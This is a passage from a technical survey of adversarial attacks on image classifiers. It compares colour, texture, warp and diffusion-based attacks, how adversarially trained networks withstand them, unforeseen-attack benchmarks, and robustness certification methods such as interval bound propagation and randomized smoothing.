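where μ is the image's average colour and μ′ is the average of the mixture. The 3 × 3 matrix T makes the spread of colours in the new image match the spread in the mixture. A substitute model, meaning a network that the attacker owns and hopes is similar to the target, selects the most damaging of 50 such mixtures. Its gradients then fine-tune the entries of T, each by no more than 0.2.

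Most of this attack's ability to fool other networks seems to come from the library. Yuan and colleagues altered images using one network and showed them to another, ResNet-18, which misclassified 57.7% of them. With fine-tuning alone and no library, ResNet-18 misclassified 24.6%, not far above its 16.1% error rate on unaltered images. One weakness of the method is that it recolours the whole picture with a single matrix, so it doesn't ensure that the sky gets the colours meant for it, and each object's colour is only approximately realistic.

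### Texture and shape

Bhattad and colleagues also built a texture attack, tAdv. It represents texture by the correlations between features in a neural network, regardless of where they occur in the picture. The attack finds a similar photograph from the wrong class and moves the original's correlations towards that photograph's, with a small extra push towards the wrong label. Large shapes survive because the attack takes only a few steps. With more steps, the image starts to look like a stylised artwork.

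A spatial warp moves pixels instead of recolouring them. The simplest kind rotates or shifts the whole picture and has three adjustable numbers, an angle and two distances. In 2018, Chaowei Xiao and colleagues proposed StAdv, which moves each pixel separately by a small amount. A smoothness term penalises moving neighbouring pixels in different directions, so the picture bends slightly. ReColorAdv's penalty on uneven colour maps is modelled on this term.

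A slight warp, like a sideways shift of the whole picture, can change pixel values by far more than the usual budget allows. If an edge separates values of 40 and 220, moving it by one pixel changes a pixel's value by 180/255.

### Searching inside a generative model

Each attack described so far varies a property that its designers chose. An attacker can vary many more properties with a generative model, which turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. Changing the code can alter colour, texture, shape and background at once. Searching over codes limits the attacker to images that the model can produce, which tend to look like photographs.

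Yang Song and colleagues introduced this approach in 2018, according to *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025). They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Their attack searches for an input code that the GAN turns into an image which an auxiliary classifier assigns to the intended class but the target classifier does not. The image is new, so there is no original to compare it with. GANs are hard to train on varied photographs, and Bhattad and colleagues note that such attacks were limited to simple datasets such as digits and faces.

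Recent attacks mostly use diffusion models. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from images, and it generates a picture by starting from noise and removing it in steps. To alter an existing photograph, the attacker runs this process in reverse to get a noisy code from which the model can rebuild a close copy of the photograph. The attacker then changes the code and runs the model forward again to produce the altered image.

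A slight change to the latent code can alter what the picture shows. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, found that attacks that pursue similarity and misclassification together tend to sacrifice similarity, so they pursue the two aims in separate steps. They first train a small set of extra weights on the one photograph, so that the model tends to rebuild it even from a disturbed code. They then change the code using the gradients of a substitute classifier, keeping every entry within a fixed distance of its starting value. This second step is essentially PGD on the latent code, with no set limit on how much the pixels can change.

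Huang and Tang's attack does not need a photograph. It starts from random noise, which a diffusion model cleans step by step into an image of the true class. After each step, the attack shifts the unfinished image slightly in the direction that makes the classifier favour the wrong class. If the attacker wants the result to resemble a particular photograph, the attack blends in the parts of that photograph that matter most for recognising the object.

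*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses only the part of the image generator Stable Diffusion that compresses a picture into a code and expands the code back into a picture. It skips the cleaning process and adjusts the code before expanding it. In the classic versions of Stable Diffusion, the code has one forty-eighth as many numbers as the picture.

These attacks all use gradients, from the target classifier or from a substitute. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradients with queries. At each cleaning step, the attack tries small changes to the code, submits the resulting images to the target classifier and observes how its probabilities change. One version also steers the diffusion model towards the class that the classifier currently ranks second. This works well, but features of that class can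 appear in the image. A gentler version instead slightly changes the numerical form of the text prompt.

*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) describes an attack that searches over written instructions for editing a photograph. A language model that can also read images proposes one edit to the background, one to the weather and one to the object's material or colour. An image editor carries them out, and the classifier's scores show which edit came closest to causing an error. The next round refines that edit and tries combining it with others. The search uses at most 100 queries in total.

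Such edits can change the correct label as well as the classifier's prediction. If a new background contains a boat, "boat" is not really a mistake. Song and colleagues therefore do not count an attack as successful when the classifier's prediction is a category mentioned in the edit. They also use the language model to check that the main object is still there. This filter is weaker than human judgement, especially since the same model proposed the edits.

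### How the families compare

| Attack | What it adjusts | Limit on pixel change | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 2 numbers | None | None |
| ReColorAdv | 49,152 numbers (CIELUV grid) | About 25/255 in the RGB version | Target's |
| cAdv | Up to 3 numbers per pixel (hints and positions) | None | Target's |
| ColorFool | 2 numbers per region | None, outside protected regions | None |
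| Natural Color Fool | Choice of colours, then 9 numbers | None | Substitute's |
| StAdv warp | 2 numbers per pixel | None | Target's |
| Diffusion attack of Jiang and colleagues | A latent code | None in pixels, but a limit on the code | Substitute's |
| Diffusion attack of Chen and colleagues (2026) | Latent codes at several steps | None in pixels, but a limit on each update | None |
| Text-instructed edits | A sentence | None | None |

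The number of parameters is a poor measure of how much an attack can change an image. ReColorAdv's grid has 16 × 32 × 32 points with three numbers each, which is sixteen times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 image contains. Yet its limits prevent it from turning red into green, which the hue shift can do with one number. The number of parameters matters more for how hard it is to find a successful attack. Random trials can explore two parameters well, but a random change to thousands usually achieves little, so attacks with many parameters need gradients or many queries.

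The measured size of a change also depends on the norm. In tests by Bhattad and colleagues, cAdv's largest change to an image averaged between 0.43 and 0.49 of the full range, compared with about 0.05 for two standard small-perturbation attacks. When they gave one of the standard attacks a much larger budget, its largest change averaged 0.21 and its L2 distance was 0.118. A version of cAdv with a largest change of 0.45 had an L2 distance of only 0.071, because the colour attack makes big changes in some places and small ones in most others.

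An attacker without access to the target's gradients can use those of a substitute network, but success depends on how similar the two networks are. Images that Yuan and colleagues made with ResNet-18 fooled VGG-19, another convolutional network, 72.1% of the time, but fooled DeiT-S, a transformer, only 32.8% of the time. Attacks that query the target avoid this problem because they use the target's own outputs. Across eleven undefended ImageNet networks, the query attack of Chen, Cheng and colleagues reduced average accuracy to 12.1% with 720 queries per image. The best substitute-based attack, a version of the one by Jiang and colleagues, reduced it to 17.7%.

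## How well do adversarially trained models withstand these attacks?

Adversarial training on a norm ball protects a classifier against some colour, warp and texture attacks, but the protection weakens as the attacker's changes get larger. Measuring this protection requires running the same attack on a norm-trained network and an undefended one. For example, if the norm-trained network labels 50% of the attacked images correctly, that is a large improvement over an undefended network that labels 3% correctly, but no improvement over one that also labels 50% correctly.

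### Free shifts in hue and saturation

In 2018, Hosseini and Poovendran ran their colour search on three CIFAR-10 networks. One was the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, then the leading defence against small perturbations.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the colour search | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary training | 93.6% | 5.7% | 6% |
| PGD training at 8/255, Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 8.4% | 10% |
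| VGG16, trained on colour shifts as well | 89.9% | 69.1% | 77% |

The norm-trained network finished 2.7 percentage points above the undefended one, and its different architecture may account for some of that. (The paper's introduction gives 8.6% instead of 8.4%.)

Hosseini and Poovendran included this network to test whether their recoloured images misled classifiers through noise-like changes. If so, a network hardened against noise should have resisted the images. It did not, which suggests that the colours themselves cause the errors.

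The attack needs only one error in 1,000 trials, so a network can score this low and still label most recoloured pictures correctly. If a network mislabelled 1 in 400 of the possible shifts of a picture, 1,000 independent trials would find such a shift about 92% of the time. A single random hue shift made the undefended VGG16 mislabel only about one image in seven.

The third network trained on the original images together with randomly recoloured ones. The hue shifts came from the whole circle and the saturation shifts from −1 to 1, with no search for the most damaging combination. Clean accuracy fell by 3.7 points, and accuracy under attack rose to 69.1%. A network can therefore learn to classify most test images correctly under every shift the search tries, so the shifts must leave enough information to identify the picture. Hosseini and Poovendran warn that the retrained network is probably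 still vulnerable to other semantic attacks.

### Small colour maps

A year later, Laidlaw and Feizi obtained much better results for norm-trained networks. They took a ResNet-32 already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it for another 50 passes through the data, on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They then attacked it with 300 gradient steps per image, compared with 100 during training. They also tested a TRADES-trained network, which seems to have been larger. In the table, "pixel noise" is an L∞ attack at 8/255, and "colour" in the combined attacks is the CIELUV version of ReColorAdv.

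| Attack | Undefended | L∞ training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| ReColorAdv, RGB version | 5.9% | 74.9% | 81.3% |
| ReColorAdv, CIELUV version | 3.0% | 50.6% | 59.2% |
| Pixel noise | 0.0% | 30.6% | 53.6% |
| StAdv warp | 0.9% | 16.0% | 26.6% |
| Colour and warp | 0.8% | 11.7% | 17.5% |
| Colour and noise | 0.0% | 8.9% | 22.0% |
| Warp and noise | 0.0% | 2.7% | 8.6% |
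| Colour, warp and noise | 0.0% | 2.2% | 5.7% |

Norm training gives partial protection against small colour changes. The RGB version of ReColorAdv lowers the TRADES network's accuracy by only about three points, although the attack may change each channel by three times the usual budget. The CIELUV version does more harm, but the TRADES network still keeps 70% of its clean accuracy and the L∞-trained network 60%, compared with 3% for the undefended network.

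L∞ training compares well with training on the colour attack itself. A ResNet-32 trained against ReColorAdv scored 45.8% under that attack, while the L∞-trained network scored 50.6%. However, the ReColorAdv-trained network scored only 5.7% under pixel noise. With only one network of each kind, the five-point difference may be due to chance, but the difference between 50.6% and 5.7% is far too large for that.

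The norm-trained networks withstand warps less well than colour maps. Even so, the TRADES network's 26.6% accuracy against warps is about the same as the 26.2% of a ResNet-32 trained on warps alone, and both are far above the undefended network's 0.9%.

Converting every image to grey, which takes less computation than adversarial training, gave little protection against ReColorAdv when Laidlaw and Feizi tried it with an undefended network. Accuracy under attack rose only from 3.0% to 4.1%, since the conversion preserves changes in lightness, and clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 88.3%. With training against ReColorAdv, the grey version did worse than the colour version, at 38.9% compared with 45.8%.

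### How far the colours may move

Hosseini and Poovendran's hue-shift attack and ReColorAdv do about equal damage to undefended networks, reducing accuracy to 5.7% and 3.0% respectively. On L∞-trained networks, the hue shift reduces accuracy to 8.4%, while ReColorAdv reduces it only to 50.6%. A better search cannot explain this difference, because the hue shift relies on random guesses while ReColorAdv follows gradients.

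However, the RGB version of ReColorAdv can change each value by only about 25, compared with the change of 150 that turned the red pixel green in the earlier example. An undefended network fails under either change. A norm-trained network is trained to tolerate changes of up to 8 in any direction, which evidently helps against well-organised changes of 25 but not against changes of 150. The two teams used different networks and colour spaces, and neither ran both attacks on the same network, so other differences may contribute. The bound on the colour map still seems the most likely reason for most of the gap.

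A claim that a classifier "resists recolouring" means little without a limit on how much the colours may change. An attacker who only needs people to recognise the object has no reason to stay within ReColorAdv's limit.

Small changes are enough to defeat these networks if the attacker combines several kinds. Under colour, warp and noise together, the L∞-trained network's accuracy drops to 2.2% and the TRADES network's to 5.7%. Part of this drop would occur even if the attacker tried the attacks one at a time, because different attacks defeat the network on different images. But the results for colour and noise show that a combined attack also succeeds on images where each attack alone fails. The TRADES network correctly classifies 84.4% of clean images, 59.2% under the colour attack and 53.6% under noise. It must therefore classify at least 59.2 + 53.6 − 84.4 = 28.4% of the images correctly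 under both attacks applied separately. Under the combined attack it classifies only 22.0% correctly, so at least 6% of the test images are misclassified under the combined attack but under neither attack alone. This is the practical counterpart of Laidlaw and Feizi's theorem about reach.

### Recoloured and retextured images made on another network

Bhattad and colleagues tested how well their colour attack, cAdv, and their texture attack, tAdv, transfer to an adversarially trained ImageNet network. They altered images until a ResNet-50 gave a chosen wrong label, then showed the same images to two versions of the larger ResNet-152, one undefended and one adversarially trained. The table gives the share of images that each version misclassified, with ranges covering four settings of each attack.

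| Attack | Undefended ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard small-perturbation attacks | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| StAdv warp | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| cAdv (colour) | 6.5% to 17.4% | 10.0% to 19.4% |
| tAdv (texture) | 10.9% to 22.3% | 2.1% to 6.9% |

Adversarial training made no clear difference to the colour attack, cAdv. Averaged over the four settings, cAdv misled the undefended network on 12.5% of the images and the adversarially trained one on 13.4%. For the texture attack, tAdv, the average fell from 16.9% to 4.8%. Bhattad and colleagues attribute cAdv's success to its large, spatially smooth changes. tAdv adds fine patterns, which are closer to the noise used in adversarial training. cAdv does not limit how far a pixel may change, so its result agrees better with the result for the hue shift than with the one for ReColorAdv.

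These rates are all low because the images were tailored to a different network. An attacker who could use the robust network's gradients would probably do much better, so the cAdv figures are best read as a minimum. In support of ColorFool, Shamsabadi and colleagues argue more generally that unrestricted colour changes survive defences better than small perturbations do. For adversarial training, the cAdv results support this claim, but the tAdv results show that it does not extend to every unrestricted attack.

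### Attacks that the defence did not foresee

Each of these experiments involved a few attacks and networks. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tried to measure more broadly how well a defence withstands unforeseen attacks, meaning types it was not trained against. They trained 48 networks, each against one of eight attacks at a given budget, and tested them on all eight. They used a subset of ImageNet with 100 of its 1,000 classes, because adversarial training on the whole set required too much computation. They called the resulting benchmark ImageNet-UA.

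Two of the eight attacks are the familiar L∞ and L2 attacks, which a defender may use in training. The benchmark reserves the other six for testing:

- **L1** limits the sum of all the pixel changes.
- **Elastic** warps the image smoothly, as StAdv does.
- **JPEG** changes the numbers that describe the image in a compressed JPEG file, instead of changing the pixels directly.
- **Fog** covers the image with a fog-like haze.
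- **Snow** adds snowflakes and adjusts their brightness and direction.
- **Gabor** overlays a pattern of fine stripes.

Each attack uses gradients to search for the most harmful version of a distortion, such as an arrangement of fog. The search takes 200 steps and tries to make the model predict a randomly chosen wrong label.

These attacks differ a good deal in strength, so a plain average of accuracies would mostly reflect the strongest ones. Kang and colleagues therefore compare each network with a specialist. For attack A at size ε, they define ATA(A, ε) as the best accuracy that any ResNet-50 achieves after adversarial training against A itself. A network's score for A uses six sizes:

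UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)],

where Acc is the network's own accuracy. The mean unforeseen attack robustness, mUAR, is the average of UAR over the six reserved attacks.

On Elastic, the specialists' accuracy falls from 85.9% at the smallest size to 22.5% at the largest, and averages 67%. A network with a UAR of 50 for Elastic therefore classifies about 33.5% of the warped images correctly. An mUAR of 50 means that the network does about half as well as six networks that each trained on the attack in question, not that it is 50% accurate.

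Testing at six sizes helps avoid overestimating robustness from small changes alone. One L2-trained network appeared to resist Elastic well at small sizes but did not hold up against larger warps. The sizes range from changes that barely reduce a specialist's accuracy to changes that bring it below 25% or start to confuse people.

The table shows how the scores depend on the training budget, given on the 0–255 scale.

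| Training | Budget | Clean accuracy | UAR for L∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞ | 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| L∞ | 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞ | 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞ | 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞ | 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2 | 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| L2 | 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L2 | 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Adversarial training with an L∞ budget of only 1 more than doubles the mUAR, from 14.0 to 30.7, and lowers clean accuracy by half a point. The mUAR peaks at 42.3 with a budget of 4 and drops to 31.8 with a budget of 32. Between budgets of 4 and 16, the score against the L∞ attack rises another 17 points, while the mUAR falls by about 5. A developer who tested only against L∞ attacks would choose the budget of 16 and get a network that is worse at nearly everything else, including classifying clean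 images. Kang and colleagues interpret this as a kind of overfitting, in which the network specialises in L∞ changes.

L2 training does better, with an mUAR of 50.7. The L2-trained network with that score is also more accurate on clean images than the network trained with an L∞ budget of 16, so the improvement does not come simply from accepting lower clean accuracy. Each image here contains 150,528 numbers. An L2 budget of 2,400 lets the attacker change all of them by about 6, or 576 of them by 100, whereas an L∞ budget of 8 limits each change to 8. Training against both norms together took twice as much computation and raised the mUAR only to 50.9.

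L2 training improves robustness even to attacks that look nothing like an L2 change, including Elastic, Snow and Gabor. Fog is the exception, with little or no gain. Of the six attacks, Fog is probably the closest to a change of colour or lighting, because it alters large areas smoothly, so this exception is consistent with the cAdv result.

The mUAR is an imperfect measure of robustness to unrestricted attacks because one of its six attacks, L1, is norm-bounded, which gives norm-trained networks an advantage on that attack. For example, a network that scored 90 on L1 and 50.7 overall would average only 43 on the other five. The mUAR also includes no attack that only recolours the image.

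### The enlarged benchmark

In October 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues published a much larger edition of the 2019 paper *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, under the same title. It contains nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new or rebuilt, and tests networks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The attacker has full access to the network and its gradients. The defender may not train on any attack that counts towards the score.

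The new score, UA2, is easier to read than the mUAR. It is the network's average accuracy under eight attacks, each at one medium size. L1 and Fog are gone from the list. Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Gabor remain, and four others join them:

- **Wood** overlays rings like the grain of wood.
- **Glitch** greys the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar.
- **Kaleidoscope** lays coloured polygons over the image and adjusts their colours and edges.
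- **Pixel** makes the image blocky, by an amount that the attack sets separately for each block.

In every case, PGD searches over a list of hidden variables, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, and a norm limits those variables instead of the pixels. Gradients make this search much more effective. When Kaufmann and colleagues used a random search of 1,000 tries per image instead, accuracy was 74.1% rather than 7.2%.

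People can still recognise most of the attacked images. In a multiple-choice test with 200 classes, the majority vote of four raters was right on 91.2% of them, compared with 95.4% of the clean images. The Glitch attack was the hardest, at 80.2%. A classifier that matched people would therefore score around 90%, and the networks in the table score far below that.

| Network | Clean | L∞ attack, 4/255 | UA2 | JPEG | Elastic | Snow | Kaleidoscope |
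|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 11.8% | 15.6% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 11.9% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ training at 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 39.0% | 23.8% | 30.2% | 2.5% |
| ViT-base, L∞ training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 26.3% | 27.1% | 8.1% |
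| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 39.1% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 42.6% | 14.2% | 46.2% |

Among the three directly comparable ResNet-50 networks, norm training raises UA2 from 1.6% to 10.0% or 13.9% but lowers clean accuracy by about 20 points. The gain varies by attack, with accuracy rising from almost zero to about 15% under Snow but staying below 1% under Kaleidoscope.

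Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but its lead for these two networks comes from a single attack, JPEG. The L2-trained ResNet-50 scores 39.7% under that attack and the L∞-trained one 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the average is 10.2% for L2 training and 10.4% for L∞ training. The 2019 results are stronger evidence for L2 training because they cover a range of budgets and attack sizes.

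The improvement also depends on the attacker optimising the attack. Kaufmann and colleagues also ran their attacks without optimisation, using random snowflakes instead of searching for the most harmful ones. The ordinary ResNet-50 did best, at 55.2%, followed by the L2-trained network at 43.2% and the L∞-trained one at 40.6%, so norm training would have lowered accuracy for a user who expects bad weather but no adversary. Each network kept roughly three quarters of its clean accuracy, and the robust networks scored lower mainly because their clean accuracy was lower.

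Much the same is true when the attacker has to work from a substitute network. Kaufmann and colleagues made attacked images on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested other networks on them. Small L∞ changes reduced the accuracy of an L∞-trained Swin transformer by only half a point, and that of an undefended ConvNeXt by about seven. Under the eight unforeseen attacks, the Swin lost more, falling from 71.1% to 50.4%, while the ConvNeXt fell from 82.1% to 67.7%. Kaleidoscope accounted for a large part of this difference, leaving the Swin with 10.7% and the ConvNeXt with 60.0%. The two networks have different architectures, so adversarial training may not be the whole cause, but it did not make the Swin safer against these images.

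UA2, like the mUAR, provides little evidence of robustness to free recolouring. The 2023 collection includes an attack on hue, saturation and value, but its limits are tight and it is one of the eleven attacks that do not count towards the score. Kaufmann and colleagues also left out attacks that search a generative model, because these are hard to bound and can be unstable. A high UA2 is therefore no evidence that a network would withstand the diffusion attacks.

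### Larger networks and more data

In the 2019 edition, size alone barely helped undefended networks. ResNet-50 had an mUAR of 13.2, and the much larger ResNeXt-101 had 13.4. Training the ResNeXt on about a billion images raised its score to 19.0. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of simple image edits, raised ResNet-50's score to 23.2 without the extra data. Both scores were far below the 50.7 from L2 adversarial training.

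Newer undefended networks do better. In the 2023 edition, ConvNeXt-V2's UA2 rises from 9.8% with 28.6 million parameters to 19.1% with 198 million. Over the same range of sizes, the UA2 of its predecessor, ConvNeXt-V1, rises from 5.1% to 10.6%. The main difference between the versions is that V2 first trains on unlabelled images, so training method seems to matter about as much as size. Kaufmann and colleagues found diminishing returns from enlarging the networks further.

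Some networks without adversarial training now beat older adversarially trained ones on unforeseen attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large's accuracy falls to zero under an L∞ attack at 4/255, but its UA2 is 19.2%, compared with 13.9% for the L2-trained ResNet-50. It also does better than the L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base under the Elastic and Kaleidoscope attacks. A network can evidently resist other attacks to some degree without being robust to small pixel changes.

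DINOv2, a large model that also learned from unlabelled images, has the highest UA2, 27.7%, but there is good reason to doubt this figure. Its measured accuracy under L∞ attack fell from 15.3% to 0.0% when Kaufmann and colleagues switched from PGD to stronger attacks from AutoAttack. The same switch lowered the L∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight attacks used to compute UA2 also use PGD, so a better optimisation method might lower DINOv2's score considerably too.

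Adversarial training still improves robustness in newer architectures. A ConvNeXt-V1 with 89 million parameters, the size of the "base" model, has a UA2 of 9.7% without it, while the L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base has 22.3%. An older network, ResNet-50, reaches only 7.9% when trained at the same L∞ budget of 4/255. ConvNeXt also loses less clean accuracy to adversarial training, and the robust ConvNeXt-base matches the clean accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50.

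The newer network, ViT-base, retains a larger share of its L∞ robustness under unforeseen attacks than ResNet-50 does, but its gap in points is no smaller. The L∞-trained ResNet-50 in the table scores 38.9% under the L∞ attack and 10.0% on UA2, so it retains 26% of its robustness and loses 29 points. ViT-base scores 57.1% and 25.8%, so it retains 45% and loses 31 points.

More training data also helps robust networks, at least on CIFAR-10, where Kaufmann and colleagues built a similar benchmark. A Wide ResNet with L∞ training at 4/255 had a UA2 of 37.3% and a clean accuracy of 89.3%. A network with the same architecture and perturbation budget, trained with 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model, reached 51.5% and 92.4%. The training procedures may have differed in other ways, but a 14-point improvement on attacks that neither network had trained on is substantial. In 2024, Bartoldson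 and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with six times as many synthetic images, so it may well do better still, but it came too late for the 2023 tests.

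## What does a robustness certificate guarantee, and what happens beyond its radius?

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on a network's robustness. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show this in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They ran PGD on an image of an eight with a perturbation radius of 0.1, 200 steps and ten random starts, and the network classified every result as an eight. An exhaustive search within the same radius found a version that the network classifies as a two.

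A robustness certificate is a proof that the classifier's label is constant over a stated set, usually an Lp ball around the input the classifier receives. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out, certification reduces to a yes-or-no decision at a radius chosen in advance, and the certified radius is the largest radius at which the answer is yes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy within the ball of that radius.

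Exact certification methods determine whether the ball contains an input with a different label. This problem is NP-complete, so the computation can become unmanageable as the network grows. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that no exact method had yet worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods, which include all those described below, are faster but sometimes fail to certify an input whose label is constant throughout the ball.

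### Following an interval through the network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with the range of values that an attacker can give each input and works out, layer by layer, the range that each number inside the network can take. For a linear layer with weights W and biases b, if the input ranges have centres μ and half-widths r, the output ranges have centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. Most networks follow a linear layer with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range.

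Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5).

The classifier's score is h₂ − h₁ − 0.05, where a positive score means "dog" and a negative one means "cat". At the input (0.5, 0.5), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 0.5, so the score is 0.45 and the label is "dog". The calculation below uses an L∞ budget of ε = 0.1.

1. Each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
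2. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and so does h₂.
4. The score is at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.05.

The bound is positive, so every point in the ball gets the label "dog". Suppose an attacker darkens both inputs to 0.2, three times the change that the budget allows. Both hidden units drop to zero, the score becomes −0.05, and the label changes to "cat". This doesn't contradict the certificate, which covers only changes of up to 0.1.

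The IBP bound of 0.05 is below the true minimum of the score in the ball, which is 0.25. The largest h₁ requires x₁ = 0.6 and the smallest h₂ requires x₁ = 0.4, so no single input produces both. IBP combines them anyway because it does not track how the hidden units depend on the same inputs.

IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so it is practical to use in training. For each training image, Gowal and colleagues combine the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible score for every other class. They train on a weighted sum of two losses, one for the network's actual scores and one for these worst-case scores. Intervals are very wide in an untrained network, so they start ε at zero and increase it slowly while shifting weight from the first loss to the second.

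PGD training lowers the loss on the worst image its search finds, while IBP training lowers an upper bound on the true maximum loss in the ball. If that bound is low enough, the network is robust throughout the ball, whether or not any attack could find the worst image.

### CROWN-IBP: lines instead of boxes

CROWN-IBP, the method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, keeps track of some of the dependence that IBP forgets. It first runs IBP to get a range from l to u for the input z of each ReLU. If l is positive, the ReLU changes nothing, and if u is negative, its output is always zero. The difficult units have l < 0 < u. CROWN-IBP encloses each of these between two straight lines:

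αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α is 1 if u is larger than |l| and 0 otherwise. It then works backwards from the score to the inputs. Wherever a unit raises the score, it substitutes the lower line, and wherever a unit reduces the score, it substitutes the upper one. The result is a single linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the true score, and its minimum over a box is easy to find.

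In the example, h₂ is always active, so it equals x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 exactly. The score subtracts h₁, whose input runs from −0.2 to 0.2, so the upper line applies: h₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. Substituting both gives

score ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.65.

The right-hand side reaches its minimum over the ball at (0.4, 0.4), where it equals 0.15. Repeating the calculation for other budgets shows how far each method can certify the label.

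| Method | Lower bound on the score at ε = 0.1 | Certifies "dog" for ε below |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.05 | 0.1125 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Exact minimum | 0.25 | 0.225 |

At ε = 0.2, neither IBP nor CROWN-IBP can certify the input, although no change of that size alters its label. A missing certificate may therefore mean that the bound is loose rather than that the input is vulnerable.

The older CROWN method runs a separate backward calculation for every hidden layer, which is too slow for training large networks. CROWN-IBP runs only one, for the final scores. The computation it needs grows with the number of classes, so it suits CIFAR-10 better than ImageNet.

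A tighter bound doesn't always certify more images, because networks adapt to the bound they were trained with. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network with IBP at 8/255 and verified it with three methods. IBP certified correct labels for 26.7% of the test images, CROWN for 17.3%, and another linear method for 8.6%. CROWN-IBP training therefore usually starts with the tighter bound, when IBP is loosest, and gradually moves to plain IBP.

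Zhang, Chen and colleagues obtained the following results on CIFAR-10. Each row shows the setting with the best certified accuracy.

| L∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 200-step PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 71.5% | 59.7% | 54.0% |
| 8/255 | 46.0% | 34.6% | 33.1% |
| 16/255 | 33.9% | 24.8% | 23.2% |

At 8/255, the true robust accuracy must lie between 33.1% and 34.6%. Making a network certifiable lowers its accuracy considerably, however. At the same budget, the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.1% and scores 44.0% under AutoAttack, though nobody has proved the second figure. Early results on larger images were much weaker. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues certified 6.1% of ImageNet images, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, at a budget of 1/255.

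### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers altogether. It takes any classifier f and builds a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often when someone adds random noise to the input:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ξ) = c) is largest, with ξ ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise ξ is Gaussian, and σ is its standard deviation for each number in the image. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues were the first to propose this as a provable defence, and Cohen and colleagues proved the best possible guarantee for it. Suppose that f gives noisy copies of x the top label with probability at least p_A and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then g's label is constant for every change with an L2 norm below

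R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If only the top label's probability p is known, p_B can be at most 1 − p, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

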